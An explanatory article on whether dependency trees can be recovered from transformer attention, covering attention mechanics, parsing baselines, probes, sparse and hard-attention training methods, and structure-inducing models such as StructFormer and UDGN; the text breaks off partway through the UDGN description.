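# Can Dependency Structure Be Read from Language Models with Hard or Sparse Attention?

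## Attention maps, dependency trees and two ways of relating them

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, most often by predicting each word from the words before it. Most current language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to build the representation of each word partly from the representations of other words. Linguists have long described sentences in a similar way, as links between pairs of words, such as a verb and its subject or a noun and its adjective. Since about 2018, researchers have asked whether the attention links inside a transformer match the ones linguists draw, and whether they could build a transformer whose links anyone can read directly.

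### Inside a transformer layer

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers, 512 in the original transformer) and adds information about the token's position. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. The vector at a position after a given layer is that position's hidden state at that layer.

Each layer contains several attention heads working side by side. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe three roles that a hidden state plays in a head, with one learned matrix for each role. Multiplying the hidden state by these matrices gives a query, a key and a value. To update position i, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at every visible position j, which yields one number per position, large when the two vectors point the same way. It turns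 these scores into weights that sum to one, multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. Queries and keys settle where a position reads from; values settle what it gets from there. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, wrote the operation for all positions at once:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each query or key vector. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large. If the entries of a query and a key were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d. When d is large, scores of that size would make the softmax gradients used in training nearly vanish.

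The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Since e to any finite power is positive, every word with a finite score gets a weight above zero, which makes the attention soft. Models that predict from left to right zero out weights only by position, replacing the scores of all later words with minus infinity before the softmax. BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in blanked-out words, has no such mask, so it reads in both directions.

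The original transformer had eight heads per layer. The smaller standard version of BERT has twelve in each of its twelve layers, 144 in all. The layer multiplies each head's output by another matrix and adds the result to the hidden state it started from. A small feedforward network then processes each position separately and adds its own output. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) follow a common convention in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* and call this running sum the residual stream. Every component reads from the stream and adds to it. After the last layer, another matrix and a softmax turn the stream into a probability for each possible next token.

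Perplexity measures how good those probabilities are. It is calculated by averaging, over a text, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, then exponentiating the result. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, the same as if it chose among twenty equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, so a constraint on attention that harms prediction raises it.

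The weights of one head on one sentence form a square table called the attention map. Row i holds the weights that word i assigns to every word, and each row sums to one. For a sentence of twenty tokens, BERT produces 144 maps of 400 weights each, or 57,600 weights in total. A single cell in a map is called an attention edge. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that such maps could make models more interpretable, and remarked that many of their heads seemed to follow the syntax of the sentence. But in soft attention every edge between visible words has some weight, so anyone who wants a graph has to decide afterwards which edges to keep.

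That decision is harder in deeper layers, which attend over hidden states that already mix information from several words. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the plural "are" agrees with "keys", not with the nearer noun "cabinet". An early head in BERT could copy the plural from "keys" to the position of "cabinet", and a later head at "are" could then read it from there. The later head's map would show "are" attending to "cabinet". A linguist would mark that edge as a mistake, although the model had tracked the subject correctly. Ferrando and colleagues call such a chain of two heads a virtual attention head, and neither head's map shows the chain. They also point out that attention weights don't reflect the size of the vectors they multiply. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 1 contributes less than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20.

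### Dependency trees and the scores they must beat

In "Book me the flight through Houston", the verb "book" is the root. "Me" and "flight" attach to "book", "the" and "Houston" attach to "flight", and "through" attaches to "Houston". When one word attaches to another, linguists call the second word the head of the first. The term "head word" avoids confusion with "attention head". Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, set three conditions for a dependency tree: a single root with no head word, exactly one head word for every other word, and a unique path from the root to each word. An attention map need not meet any of them. Even if one keeps only the largest weight in each row, the remaining edges can form loops. Getting a tree requires a further step such as spanning-tree decoding, which finds the highest-scoring set of edges that forms a tree.

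The usual score for a tree is the unlabelled attachment score (UAS), the percentage of words attached to the same head word as in a reference parse. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a parser that wrongly attached "me" to "flight" but attached every other word in the Houston sentence correctly, for a UAS of five out of six, or 83%.

A rule that attaches every word to the next one gets some dependencies right without any knowledge of grammar. In the Houston sentence, it is right for "the" and "through", two out of six. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran this rule on *Wall Street Journal* text and got a UAS of 26.3. The best of BERT's 144 heads got 34.5, only about eight points more.

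Each grammatical relation needs its own baseline, because many relations typically link words a certain distance apart. For each relation, Clark and colleagues found the fixed offset that worked best, such as "the head word is two places to the left". One head in BERT links a particle to its verb (the "up" in "give up") 99.1% of the time, but always guessing the previous word gives 91.4%. Another head links direct objects to their verbs 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for the best offset. The second head is much better evidence of syntax because it beats its baseline by far more. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, added a copy of BERT with random weights to test the architecture without training. On subjects, the best head of the larger BERT scored 60.7%, the positional rule 40.4% and the random copy 16.8%.

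Scores from different papers can seldom be compared directly. Htut and colleagues ignored the direction of each link, which makes matches easier. Without direction, the next-word rule matches three of the five links in the Houston sentence. Scores also depend on the annotation scheme. The parse here follows Universal Dependencies, which now covers more than 100 languages. Clark and colleagues used the older Stanford scheme, which attaches "Houston" to "through" and "through" to "flight". Under that scheme, the next-word rule would get only one word in six right.

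### The choice of a word as a latent variable

A latent variable is a quantity that a model must infer because it is not in the data. The head word of each word is marked in treebanks, which are collections of parsed sentences, but not in ordinary text. Wu (2022), in *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing*, represents a parse of n words as a table of n² zeros and ones, one for each possible edge, with constraints on which tables count as trees. The table is a latent structure if a model must fill it in as a step toward another prediction and learns only from its errors on that prediction. The tree that the trained model assigns to a sentence is an induced structure.

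The same idea applies to one head and one word. Let zᵢ be the word that word i reads from. Nobody labels it. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the attention weights as a probability distribution over positions, so one can treat the weight αᵢⱼ as the probability that zᵢ = j. The output of the head,

Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ,

is then the average of what the head would have read under every possible choice. Soft attention never makes the choice. Hard attention does: it takes the highest-scoring j and passes on vⱼ alone, which leaves one edge per word and no threshold to argue about.

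Hard attention is difficult to train. Changing one score slightly almost always leaves the same word with the highest score, so the derivative of the choice is zero, except at a tie, where it is undefined. Gradient descent therefore can't use it to find a better word. Trying every pattern is also impractical, because ten words that each choose one of ten allow ten billion patterns, a billion of which are trees if the root counts as choosing itself. Several techniques avoid these problems, including sparsemax, a substitute for softmax that can output exact zeros, and Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation to a random draw.

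Researchers can therefore get structure from a language model in two ways. One is explicit routing, in which they constrain the model in advance to make a discrete choice of links during its computation, so that they can inspect the graph afterwards. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the residual stream, splitting it into separate channels so that researchers don't have to disentangle overlapping computations later.

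The alternative is to leave attention soft and apply a probe, a procedure that recovers structure from the trained model. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier on all of BERT's attention maps, with word vectors added, and reached a UAS of 77. No single head comes near that score, but the classifier learns from human parses, so some of the syntactic knowledge may come from the classifier rather than from BERT. Extracting structure without training avoids this problem, but it assumes that every syntactically linked pair of words gets a higher weight than every unlinked pair. *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax* (2022) identifies this assumption and rejects it, because a high weight can equally reflect two words that refer to the same thing or have similar meanings.

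### Plausibility and faithfulness

A tree extracted by one of these methods is plausible if it looks right to a human reader, and faithful if it describes what produced the model's output. UAS measures agreement with annotators, which is a kind of plausibility. It does not measure faithfulness, because a tree could match the reference exactly and play no part in the prediction, and the model could use a graph that no linguist would draw.

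In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, over half of the attention goes to a separator marker that closes each stretch of text. Clark and colleagues measured how strongly BERT's training loss responds to small changes in those attention weights and found that it hardly responds from layer 5 on. They suspect that a head attends to the marker when the head's usual function does not apply. Gradients describe only the effect of small changes, so this is weaker evidence than removing the attention would give, but it is enough to show that a large weight need not be important.

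To establish faithfulness, researchers have to delete or replace a link and see whether the model's prediction changes. Few studies intervene in this way. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers and found that 81% of the work relied on observation alone. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% recovered syntactic information, but the review warns that recovering it does not show that the model uses it.

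Interventions often aim to isolate a circuit, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines as a sparse subgraph of the model's computation responsible for a given behaviour. The nodes are usually attention heads and feedforward networks, and the edges run between them through the residual stream. An attention edge, by contrast, joins two word positions inside one head, so a model can have very few attention edges and still need a large circuit.

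### Where researchers part

Some researchers build a parser into the language model, so that an induced tree determines which other words each word can attend to. Others keep ordinary attention and prune it to a few edges, or go further and make the whole computation discrete. Other researchers would rather leave attention soft and rely on probes, and some doubt that attention weights in any form explain predictions.

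Researchers disagree about whether the structures match human parses, and whether the same structure reappears when the model is retrained from a different random start. They also disagree about whether the model's computation depends on the chosen links. If it does, the model should predict better than a random-route control, a copy that draws its links at random. It is also disputed what explicit routing reveals that a good probe would have missed, and how much extra perplexity and computing time that justifies.

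## How a network is trained to make discrete choices

Comparing a model that chooses its links with one that doesn't requires training the first kind, which is difficult because a hard choice has a zero derivative, so no gradient passes back through it. Methods for getting around this differ in how accurate their gradients are and in whether the trained model picks one link or still blends several.

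### Why an argmax blocks learning

Suppose a left-to-right model is predicting the next word after "The letters on the desk". One head at the last position gives "letters" a score of 1.2, "desk" 0.8 and "on" 0.1. If we leave out the two copies of "the", a softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. An argmax selects the option with the highest score, so the weights become 1, 0 and 0.

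Write s for the scores, z for the weights and ℓ for the loss, the model's error on the next word. By the chain rule,

∂ℓ/∂s = (∂z/∂s)ᵀ ∂ℓ/∂z

The factor ∂ℓ/∂z measures how the loss would change if the head passed on a little more of each word's value, and it poses no problem. The factor ∂z/∂s is zero because the weights change only when a different word gets the highest score. If the score of "desk" rose from 0.8 to 1.19, the weights would stay at 1, 0 and 0; just past 1.2, they would jump to 0, 1 and 0. The product is therefore also zero, so the query and key matrices, which produce the scores, get no training signal through this head. The value matrix still gets one because the selected value reaches the output. A head that keeps the k highest-scoring words is equally hard to train to choose which k to keep.

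*Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (Niculae, Corro et al., 2025) sorts the methods for training a network to make discrete choices into three families. Continuous relaxations replace the argmax with a smoother function. Surrogate gradients keep the argmax but replace its derivative with an invented one. Probabilistic methods treat the choice as random and train on the expected loss. Relaxations and surrogates both need a network that can process an average of the options. They therefore suit attention, where the average of two value vectors is another vector, but not a model that writes a computer program and runs it, because the average of two programs can't be run.

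### Sparsemax and entmax

Three weights that are non-negative and sum to one correspond to a point in a triangle, with the three one-word choices at its corners. The general name for this shape, with any number of words, is the probability simplex. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed taking the point of the simplex nearest to the scores:

sparsemax(s) = argmin ‖p − s‖², over all p in the simplex

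The nearest point often lies on the boundary, where at least one weight is exactly zero.

To find it for the example, ignore for a moment the rule against negative weights. Minimising the distance while holding the sum at one (with a Lagrange multiplier τ) gives pᵢ = sᵢ − τ, so every score drops by the same amount. The three scores add up to 2.1, so 2.1 − 3τ = 1 and τ is about 0.37. That would give "on" a weight of −0.27, which the rule forbids. Set "on" to zero and solve again for the other two words:

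(1.2 − τ) + (0.8 − τ) = 1, so τ = 0.5

Sparsemax gives each word a weight of max(sᵢ − τ, 0), where sᵢ is the word's score and the threshold τ is set so that the weights sum to one. Here τ is 0.5, so "letters" gets 0.7, "desk" gets 0.3, and "on", with a score of only 0.1, gets zero. The squared distance from the scores to these weights is 0.51, compared with 0.69 for the argmax choice of 1, 0 and 0.

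Sparsemax puts all the weight on one word only if that word's score is at least 1 higher than the next highest. "Letters" leads by 0.4, so the output is still a mixture. Dividing all the scores by 0.4 would raise the lead to exactly 1 and make the choice hard. Softmax would still give every word some weight, however much the scores were scaled up.

Raising the score of "letters" by 0.1 moves 0.05 of the weight to it from "desk". But the weight of "on" has a derivative of zero with respect to every score, and a small change to the score of "on" changes no weights. If "on" were the most useful word, training on this sentence could not teach the head to attend to it. Training on other sentences would have to raise its score above the threshold. Even so, Martins and Astudillo found that a sparsemax model did about as well as a softmax one on natural language inference, the task of judging whether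 one sentence follows from another, while attending to fewer words.

Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, connected the two functions. Both choose the p that maximises p·s + H(p), where H is an entropy, a measure of how evenly p spreads its weight. With no entropy term, the maximum lies at a corner of the simplex, which is the argmax. Shannon's entropy gives softmax, and the Gini entropy, ½ Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), gives sparsemax. A family of entropies with a parameter α gives everything in between:

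α-entmax(s)ᵢ = max((α − 1)sᵢ − τ, 0)^(1/(α−1))

*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) explains that α-entmax approaches softmax as α falls towards 1 and equals sparsemax at α = 2. At α = 1.5, the example scores become weights of about 0.61, 0.34 and 0.05, so "on" keeps some weight. A word takes all the weight when its score exceeds the next highest by at least 1/(α − 1). This threshold is 2 at α = 1.5 and grows without limit as α approaches 1.

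A smaller α has an advantage in training. The sparsemax derivative depends only on which words receive nonzero weight, so weights of 0.99 and 0.01 give the same derivative as 0.5 and 0.5. With other values of α, the derivative also depends on the weights themselves, which Peters and colleagues suggest may make it more informative. Training is modestly slower than with softmax. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019), which let each attention head learn its own α on four machine translation datasets, reports training at 75% of softmax's speed, or 90% with α fixed at 1.5, with no loss of translation quality.

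### Weights over whole trees

If a model applies sparsemax to each word separately, the remaining edges can form a loop. To rule out loops, it has to score whole trees, usually by adding up the scores of their edges.

Kim and colleagues did this in 2017 with structured attention networks. They gave each tree T a probability proportional to exp(score of T), as a softmax over all possible trees would. The weight of an edge is then its marginal, the total probability of the trees that contain it:

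P(edge) = Σ exp(score of T), over trees with the edge, ÷ Σ exp(score of T), over all trees

Each word receives an average of the other words' vectors, weighted by the probability that each of those words is its head. An algorithm that reuses partial sums can compute these probabilities, called marginals, without listing every possible dependency tree. Every step is differentiable, so the gradient is exact.

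The computing time depends on the algorithm. Wu reports that the inside-outside algorithm, which suits trees without crossing edges, can make a model more than ten times slower because it is hard to run in parallel. Liu and Lapata (2018) switched to the matrix-tree theorem, which expresses the sum over all trees as a determinant. Their version allows crossing edges and ran about as fast as ordinary attention.

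In "I saw the man with the telescope", "telescope" can attach to "saw" or to "man". Suppose two trees differ only in that edge, which scores 1.2 in one and 0.8 in the other, and every other tree scores far lower. The marginals of the two edges are then about 0.60 and 0.40. Structured attention respects the constraints on trees, but it is still soft because even implausible edges, such as one from "telescope" to "the", keep a small positive weight.

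SparseMAP, which Niculae and other co-authors introduced in 2018, applies the idea of sparsemax to trees. If a table of zeros and ones represents each tree, the weighted averages of those tables form a solid shape with one tree at each corner. SparseMAP projects the edge scores s onto that shape:

SparseMAP(s) = argmin ‖μ − s‖², over all averages μ of valid trees

The method needs only a routine that finds the single best tree. It calls this routine repeatedly with adjusted scores and keeps a short list of trees with their weights. For the telescope sentence, one tree gets a weight of 0.7, the other gets 0.3, and all remaining trees get exactly zero. According to Wu's survey, the trees with nonzero weight can reflect real ambiguity in the sentence. The short list is easier to read than a table of small marginals, but "telescope" still has two head words, each with part of the weight.

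### Sampling one choice at a time

A model can also draw a single word at random, using the softmax weights as probabilities, and be trained to minimize the expected loss. Suppose the correct next word is "are", and the model gives it a probability of 0.6 if it draws "letters", 0.1 if it draws "desk" and 0.2 if it draws "on". The losses (negative logarithms) are 0.51, 2.30 and 1.61, and their average, weighted by the softmax probabilities, is 1.29. Soft attention instead runs the rest of the network once, on a weighted average of the three words' values. The two methods give the same loss if the loss is a linear function of that weighted average, which it seldom is in a deep network.

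The expected loss has a usable gradient even though each draw is discrete. Because the derivative of p equals p times the derivative of log p,

∇ Σⱼ pⱼ ℓⱼ = Σⱼ pⱼ ℓⱼ ∇ log pⱼ

The right-hand side is an average over draws, so we can estimate it by drawing a word j and computing ℓⱼ ∇ log pⱼ. This is called the score-function estimator, or REINFORCE. It is unbiased, which means its average over many draws is the true gradient. It doesn't require the derivative of the loss with respect to the choice, so it works even when the choice is a computer program.

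Its weakness is that its estimates have high variance. In the example, the true derivative of the expected loss with respect to the score of "letters" is −0.39, so gradient descent should raise that score. Drawing "desk" gives an estimate of −1.15, and drawing "on" gives −0.80. Drawing "letters", the best choice, gives +0.26, which would lower its score. The head draws "letters" about half the time, so about half of the updates lower the score, although the average update over many draws raises it.

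A common fix is to subtract a baseline, such as a running average of past losses, from the loss before multiplying. This leaves the estimates' average unchanged. With a baseline of 1.29, the three estimates become −0.39 for "letters", −0.51 for "desk" and −0.16 for "on", all in the right direction. Niculae and colleagues advise against ever using the estimator without a correction of this kind.

Gumbel-softmax takes a different approach to the noise. For each word, draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and add g = −log(−log u) to the word's score. The word with the highest total then follows exactly the softmax probabilities. With u at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, the example scores become 1.01, 1.47 and 0.47, so "desk" wins this draw. The argmax still blocks the gradient, so the method replaces it with

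softmax((s + g) / γ)

where γ is called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, "desk" gets a weight of 0.50 in this draw; at 0.1 it gets 0.99. Training can start warm and cool down, so that the samples become nearly discrete.

At any temperature above zero, Gumbel-softmax optimises a model that uses blends of options, so its gradient is a biased estimate of the discrete model's gradient. Lowering the temperature reduces this bias, but it also makes the gradient almost zero for most draws and very large for draws where the top options are nearly tied. Niculae and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the temperature well above zero, but low enough that the blends still resemble discrete choices.

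The straight-through estimator is biased. In the forward pass, the head takes the argmax and passes on one word's value. In the backward pass, the training program replaces ∂z/∂s with the identity matrix or the derivative of a softmax, so words that the head did not choose can also receive a signal. If the head reads "letters", the signal for "desk" comes from ∂ℓ/∂z, which measures the effect of adding a small amount of "desk". Switching completely from "letters" to "desk" could have a very different effect, which is the source of the bias. The plain version has no sampling variance because it draws nothing at random. A popular hybrid, straight-through Gumbel-softmax, makes a random discrete choice in the forward pass and uses the Gumbel-softmax derivative in the backward pass.

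Researchers only partly understand why such a crude substitute works. Wu cites a 2019 analysis in which Yin and colleagues showed that a well-chosen substitute correlates with a direction that reduces the loss. Mihaylova and colleagues (2020) compared surrogate gradients with relaxations on a task where they knew the correct hidden structure. According to Niculae and colleagues, both methods reached similar accuracy on the final task. Relaxations converged faster and depended less on the random initialization, but straight-through methods recovered the intended structure better, which matters more than speed for reading a parse out of a model.

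### The attended word and its posterior

When there are few options, a model can avoid both sampling and blending by trying them all. It runs the prediction step once for each word and averages the resulting probabilities:

p(y) = Σⱼ p(z = j) p(y | z = j)

Here y is the correct next word and z is the word that the head reads from. In the example, the sum is 0.50 × 0.6 + 0.33 × 0.1 + 0.17 × 0.2, or about 0.37. The calculation is exact, and its gradient has no bias or sampling noise.

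Deng and colleagues (2018) built variational attention on this view. Before the model sees the next word, the attention weights are its prior over z. Once it knows that the next word was "are", Bayes' rule gives a posterior: 0.82 for "letters" and 0.09 for each of the others. The plural verb is evidence that "letters" was the right place to look. In larger models the exact posterior can be too expensive, so a second network, which sees the correct answer during training, learns an approximation q. Training then maximises a lower bound on log p(y):

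Σⱼ qⱼ log p(y | z = j) − KL(q ‖ p)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as q moves away from the prior p. If q equals the prior, the term is zero and the bound is minus the expected loss, −1.29. If q equals the true posterior, the bound rises to −1.00, which equals log p(y). The bound rises because q shifts weight to the word that explains the answer, away from the words to which the head gave the most weight. After training, the correct next word is unknown, so the model must use the prior.

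Niculae and colleagues report that the version that computed exact sums did best in Deng's translation experiments. That model made one alignment choice per output word, whereas a single transformer layer with twelve heads, each choosing one of twenty words, has 20¹² possible combinations, or about four quadrillion.

Sparse probabilities can shrink such sums, because options with zero probability need no evaluation. Correia and colleagues (2020) tested this in a game between two networks that see the same 16 images in different orders. The sender picks an image and sends one code word from a vocabulary of 256, and the receiver must identify the image. The best sampling method succeeded 55.36% of the time, while summing over all 256 code words succeeded 93.37% of the time. Sparsemax did almost as well, at 93.35%, with an average of only 3.13 evaluations. It sets the probabilities of separate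 code words, so the receiver always gets a single word rather than a blend. The saving depends on the network learning to concentrate probability on a few words, since equal scores would give all 256 a nonzero probability.

### Independent gates

All the methods so far divide a fixed total weight among the words. With gates, each edge is instead kept or dropped separately, so a word can end up with several edges or none. The gate on edge (i, j) is a Bernoulli variable that equals 1 (open) with probability πᵢⱼ and 0 (closed) otherwise, and it multiplies the edge's attention weight. Usually πᵢⱼ is the sigmoid of a learned score a, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which lies between 0 and 1.

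Left alone, the gates have no reason to close, so training adds a penalty:

expected loss + λ Σ πᵢⱼ

The expected number of open gates is the sum of the gates' probabilities of being open. Three gates with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 have an expected total of 1.6. The number of open gates in any draw is a whole number, but the expected number changes smoothly with the probabilities, so it has an ordinary derivative.

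The constant λ is the penalty for each edge. With all the other gates fixed, let ℓ₁ be the loss when this gate is open and ℓ₀ the loss when it is closed. If the gate is open with probability π, the expected cost is πℓ₁ + (1 − π)ℓ₀ + λπ, and its derivative with respect to π is ℓ₁ − ℓ₀ + λ. Training therefore raises π if the edge reduces the loss by more than λ and lowers it if the reduction is smaller. Because the cost is linear in π, its minimum is at 0 or 1 unless the reduction equals λ exactly, so the objective favours gates that are always open or always closed.

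Any of the sampling estimators can supply the gradient of the expected loss. Louizos and colleagues (2018) instead draw a number k between 0 and 1 from a continuous distribution, stretch it to a wider range, and clip the result to between 0 and 1 to get the gate's value. If the wider range runs from −0.1 to 1.1, values of k below about 0.08 become exactly 0 and values above about 0.92 become exactly 1. In between, the gate is partly open and has an ordinary derivative. The penalty is then the sum of each gate's probability of not being fully shut.

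Wu describes an early application in which Lei and colleagues (2016) used the score-function estimator to train one network to select words from a text and another to make a prediction from those words alone. Accuracy stayed close to that of a model given the full text, although the selected words usually made up no more than 30% of it. Researchers have since applied gates to attention edges instead of words, in the pretrained language models GPT-2 and OLMo.

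### Discrete choices in the finished model

A method can use discrete draws in training and leave a mixture in the finished model, or the reverse.

| Method | Gradient | Discrete at test time | Still a mixture at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax, entmax | Exact | Which words get zero weight | The words that remain |
| Tree marginals | Exact | Nothing | All possible edges |
| SparseMAP | Exact | Which trees get zero weight | The few trees that remain |
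| Score-function estimator | Unbiased, high variance | The chosen word or tree | Nothing |
| Gumbel-softmax | Biased; variance grows as it cools | The choice, if an argmax replaces the softmax | The words' values, if the softmax stays |
| Straight-through | Biased; no sampling variance unless combined with Gumbel noise | The chosen word or tree | Nothing |
| Variational attention, exact sums | Exact | Each option, evaluated separately | The predictions, averaged over options |
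| Bernoulli gates | Depends on the estimator | Which edges are open | The values read through open edges |

Keeping only the largest weight after training turns a mixture into a choice. This makes the graph easier to read, but it changes the computation, so accuracy may drop. For example, the later layers of a sparsemax model may have adapted to receiving 0.7 of "letters" and 0.3 of "desk", and they would now receive "letters" alone. Straight-through and score-function training avoid this mismatch because the later layers receive single choices from the start. With gates, a head can still mix several words. If the gate for "on" closes and the head rescales the rest, "letters" and "desk" have weights of 0.60 and 0.40. The open edges show which words the head can read, but ordinary soft weights still determine how much it takes from each.

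### Simulating hard attention with soft attention

Hard attention is awkward to train, but soft attention can simulate it under certain conditions, as Yang, Strobl and colleagues (2026) proved in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*.

Lowering the temperature brings the softmax closer to a discrete choice. Dividing the example scores by 0.1 raises the weight of "letters" to 0.98. However, the same temperature is too high for longer texts. If "letters" scores 1.2 and 999 other words each score 0.8, the small weights of the others add up, and "letters" gets only 0.05. Lowering the temperature to 0.04 raises its weight to 0.96. The temperature must therefore be lower for longer texts and for smaller gaps between the best score and the rest.

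An earlier theorem by Hahn (2020) shows why some such device is necessary. It applies to softmax transformers with fixed parameters, bounded position vectors, and operations at each position that cannot magnify small differences without limit. In such a transformer, changing one symbol in a text of n symbols can change any output by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. Under hard attention, changing a single symbol can flip the output, however long the text is.

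Yang and colleagues avoid this limit by either lowering the temperature or letting the position vectors grow as the input gets longer. They first treat transformers in which each head reads exactly one position. With no position information beyond masking, these models can compute exactly what can be expressed in linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "since the last A, every symbol has been B". A soft transformer can compute any such formula with suitable position vectors and a temperature of 1/n, where n is the input length. After each step, its feedforward networks make approximate answers exact by rounding values up to 1/4 to 0 and values of 3/4 or more to 1.

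The more general theorem covers heads that divide their attention equally among tied words. Any such transformer has a soft counterpart with the same parameters, whose outputs get arbitrarily close to the original's at a low enough temperature. The required temperature is not much lower than the smallest gap between the best score and the next lower one. With no rounding step, errors pass from layer to layer, and the bound contains a constant that grows exponentially with depth.

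These results establish which models exist, but they do not show that gradient descent would find the soft counterpart. Yang and colleagues leave the interaction with training to future work. Their constructions also omit layer normalisation, a rescaling step in most real transformers. The theorem does not cover the opposite direction either. A soft model trained in the usual way may depend on its blends, and a hard model with the same parameters may not reproduce it. Even a soft model that successfully simulates a hard one still has soft attention, so it does not directly provide a graph.

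## The case for building a parser into the language model

The most direct way to get a graph out of a language model is to put a parser inside it. The parser produces a structure for the sentence, the rest of the network predicts words using that structure, and the prediction errors train both parts. In *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025) call such systems structure-inducing language models and retrain three of them on the same data. The idea is older than transformers. In *Latent Tree Language Model*, Brychcín (2016) learned dependency trees from raw text by repeatedly moving words to new parents.

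Advocates start from the ambiguity of sentences such as "Fruit flies like a banana", which can mean that insects enjoy a banana or that fruit travels through the air as a banana does. In *Generative Pretrained Structured Transformers*, Hu, Ji and colleagues (2024) argue that human readers make explicit decisions about how words combine, while an ordinary transformer leaves these decisions implicit and entangled. They want the model to group words as a step of its computation, and to learn to do so without annotation, as infants do. Annotated trees are scarce. The standard training set for English dependency parsing has about 40,000 sentences, all from the *Wall Street Journal*, while Hu and colleagues could train without annotation on a corpus of 9 billion tokens.

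A parser that learns from the task can also adapt to it. Hashimoto and Tsuruoka (2017), in *Neural Machine Translation with Source-Side Latent Graph Parsing*, built an English-to-Japanese translation model whose parser could learn from translation errors alone. One test sentence contained "a path which crosses a sphere obliquely existed". A parser trained on newspaper text attached "obliquely" to "existed", and a translation model with no graph made the same mistake. The model with the latent parser correctly attached it to "crosses". On 100,000 sentence pairs, however, that model barely beat the one with no graph, scoring 28.7 against 28.6 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. A version that used fixed parses from the newspaper-trained parser scored 26.8. The sentences came from scientific abstracts, so the low score may reflect the change of subject as much as any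 fault in human-annotated syntax.

There is also reason to expect the learned structure to resemble a linguist's analysis. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Unsupervised Dependency Graph Network* that some dependency relations may be efficient routes for passing information through a sentence. If so, training a model to predict words using a limited set of links should lead it to use those relations, and its parse would be both plausible and faithful.

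### Distances, heights and head probabilities

*StructFormer* (Shen, Tay and colleagues, December 2020) describes a transformer that predicts blanked-out words while inducing two kinds of tree. Its parser is a small convolutional network that computes a vector for each word from the word and its near neighbours. From these vectors it produces a distance for each gap between adjacent words and a height for each word. For "Dogs chase small cats", suppose the three distances are 3, 2 and 1, and the four heights are 3.5, 4.5, 1.5 and 2.5.

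The distances determine the phrases. Splitting the sentence at the largest distance separates "dogs" from "chase small cats", and splitting again separates "chase" from "small cats". Linguists call these nested phrases constituents, and the tree that records the splits is a constituency tree. Adding the heights gives the dependencies, because the tallest word in each phrase is its head.

The parser finds a word's head by extending a phrase from that word in each direction until it reaches a gap whose distance exceeds the word's height. "Small" has a height of 1.5, so its phrase extends across the gap of 1 on its right but not the gap of 2 on its left. The phrase is therefore "small cats", and "small" attaches to the taller word, "cats". "Cats" has a height of 2.5, so its phrase extends as far as "chase", and it attaches to "chase". The phrase for "dogs" extends across every gap, so "dogs"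 also attaches to "chase", which is the root because no word is taller.

That procedure has no useful derivative, so StructFormer replaces each comparison with a probability:

P(word i gets past gap k) = sigmoid((δᵢ − τₖ) / μ)

Here δ is a height, τ is a distance and μ is a learned temperature. A word gets past several gaps only if it gets past the largest. A softmax over the heights, with its own temperature, replaces the choice of the tallest word. With both temperatures at 0.25, "small" gets past the gap on its right with probability 0.88 and the one on its left with probability 0.12. Summing over all possible phrases gives a probability of 0.76 that "cats" is the head word of "small" and 0.12 that "chase" is. The model discards the remaining 0.12, which falls on "small" itself. Repeating this calculation for every word fills a matrix of head probabilities.

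The matrix then limits attention. In each head, the weight with which word i reads from word j is

[a · P(j is the head word of i) + (1 − a) · P(i is the head word of j)] × sigmoid(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d)

where a is a learned number between 0 and 1 that sets how far this attention head follows links upward or downward. The sigmoid replaces the usual softmax, so words do not compete for a fixed total. If a is 1 and the sigmoid gives 0.5, "small" reads from "cats" with a weight of 0.38. It reads from "dogs" with a weight below 0.0001, whatever the query and key. Information about "dogs" can still reach "small" after a few layers, by way of "chase" and "cats". Every step is smooth, so the error on the blanked-out words passes back through the matrix and adjusts the distances and heights.

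### A graph that gates attention

The Unsupervised Dependency Graph Network (UDGN), from 2022, keeps StructFormer's division into a parser and a predictor but drops the distances and heights. Its parser is a biLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the sentence once in each direction. For each word, it computes one vector for the word's role as a head and another for its role as a dependent. The dot product of word i's dependent vector and word j's head vector, after scaling and a softmax, gives pᵢⱼ, the probability that word i depends on word j. Unlike StructFormer, which can only produce trees without crossing edges, UDGN's parser allows crossing edges and even loops.

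The model next removes the direction of each link. It treats the two possible directions as independent events and computes the probability that at least one holds:

mᵢⱼ = pᵢⱼ + pⱼᵢ − pᵢⱼpⱼᵢ

If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1, m is 0.82. Adding them without the last term could give a total above 1.

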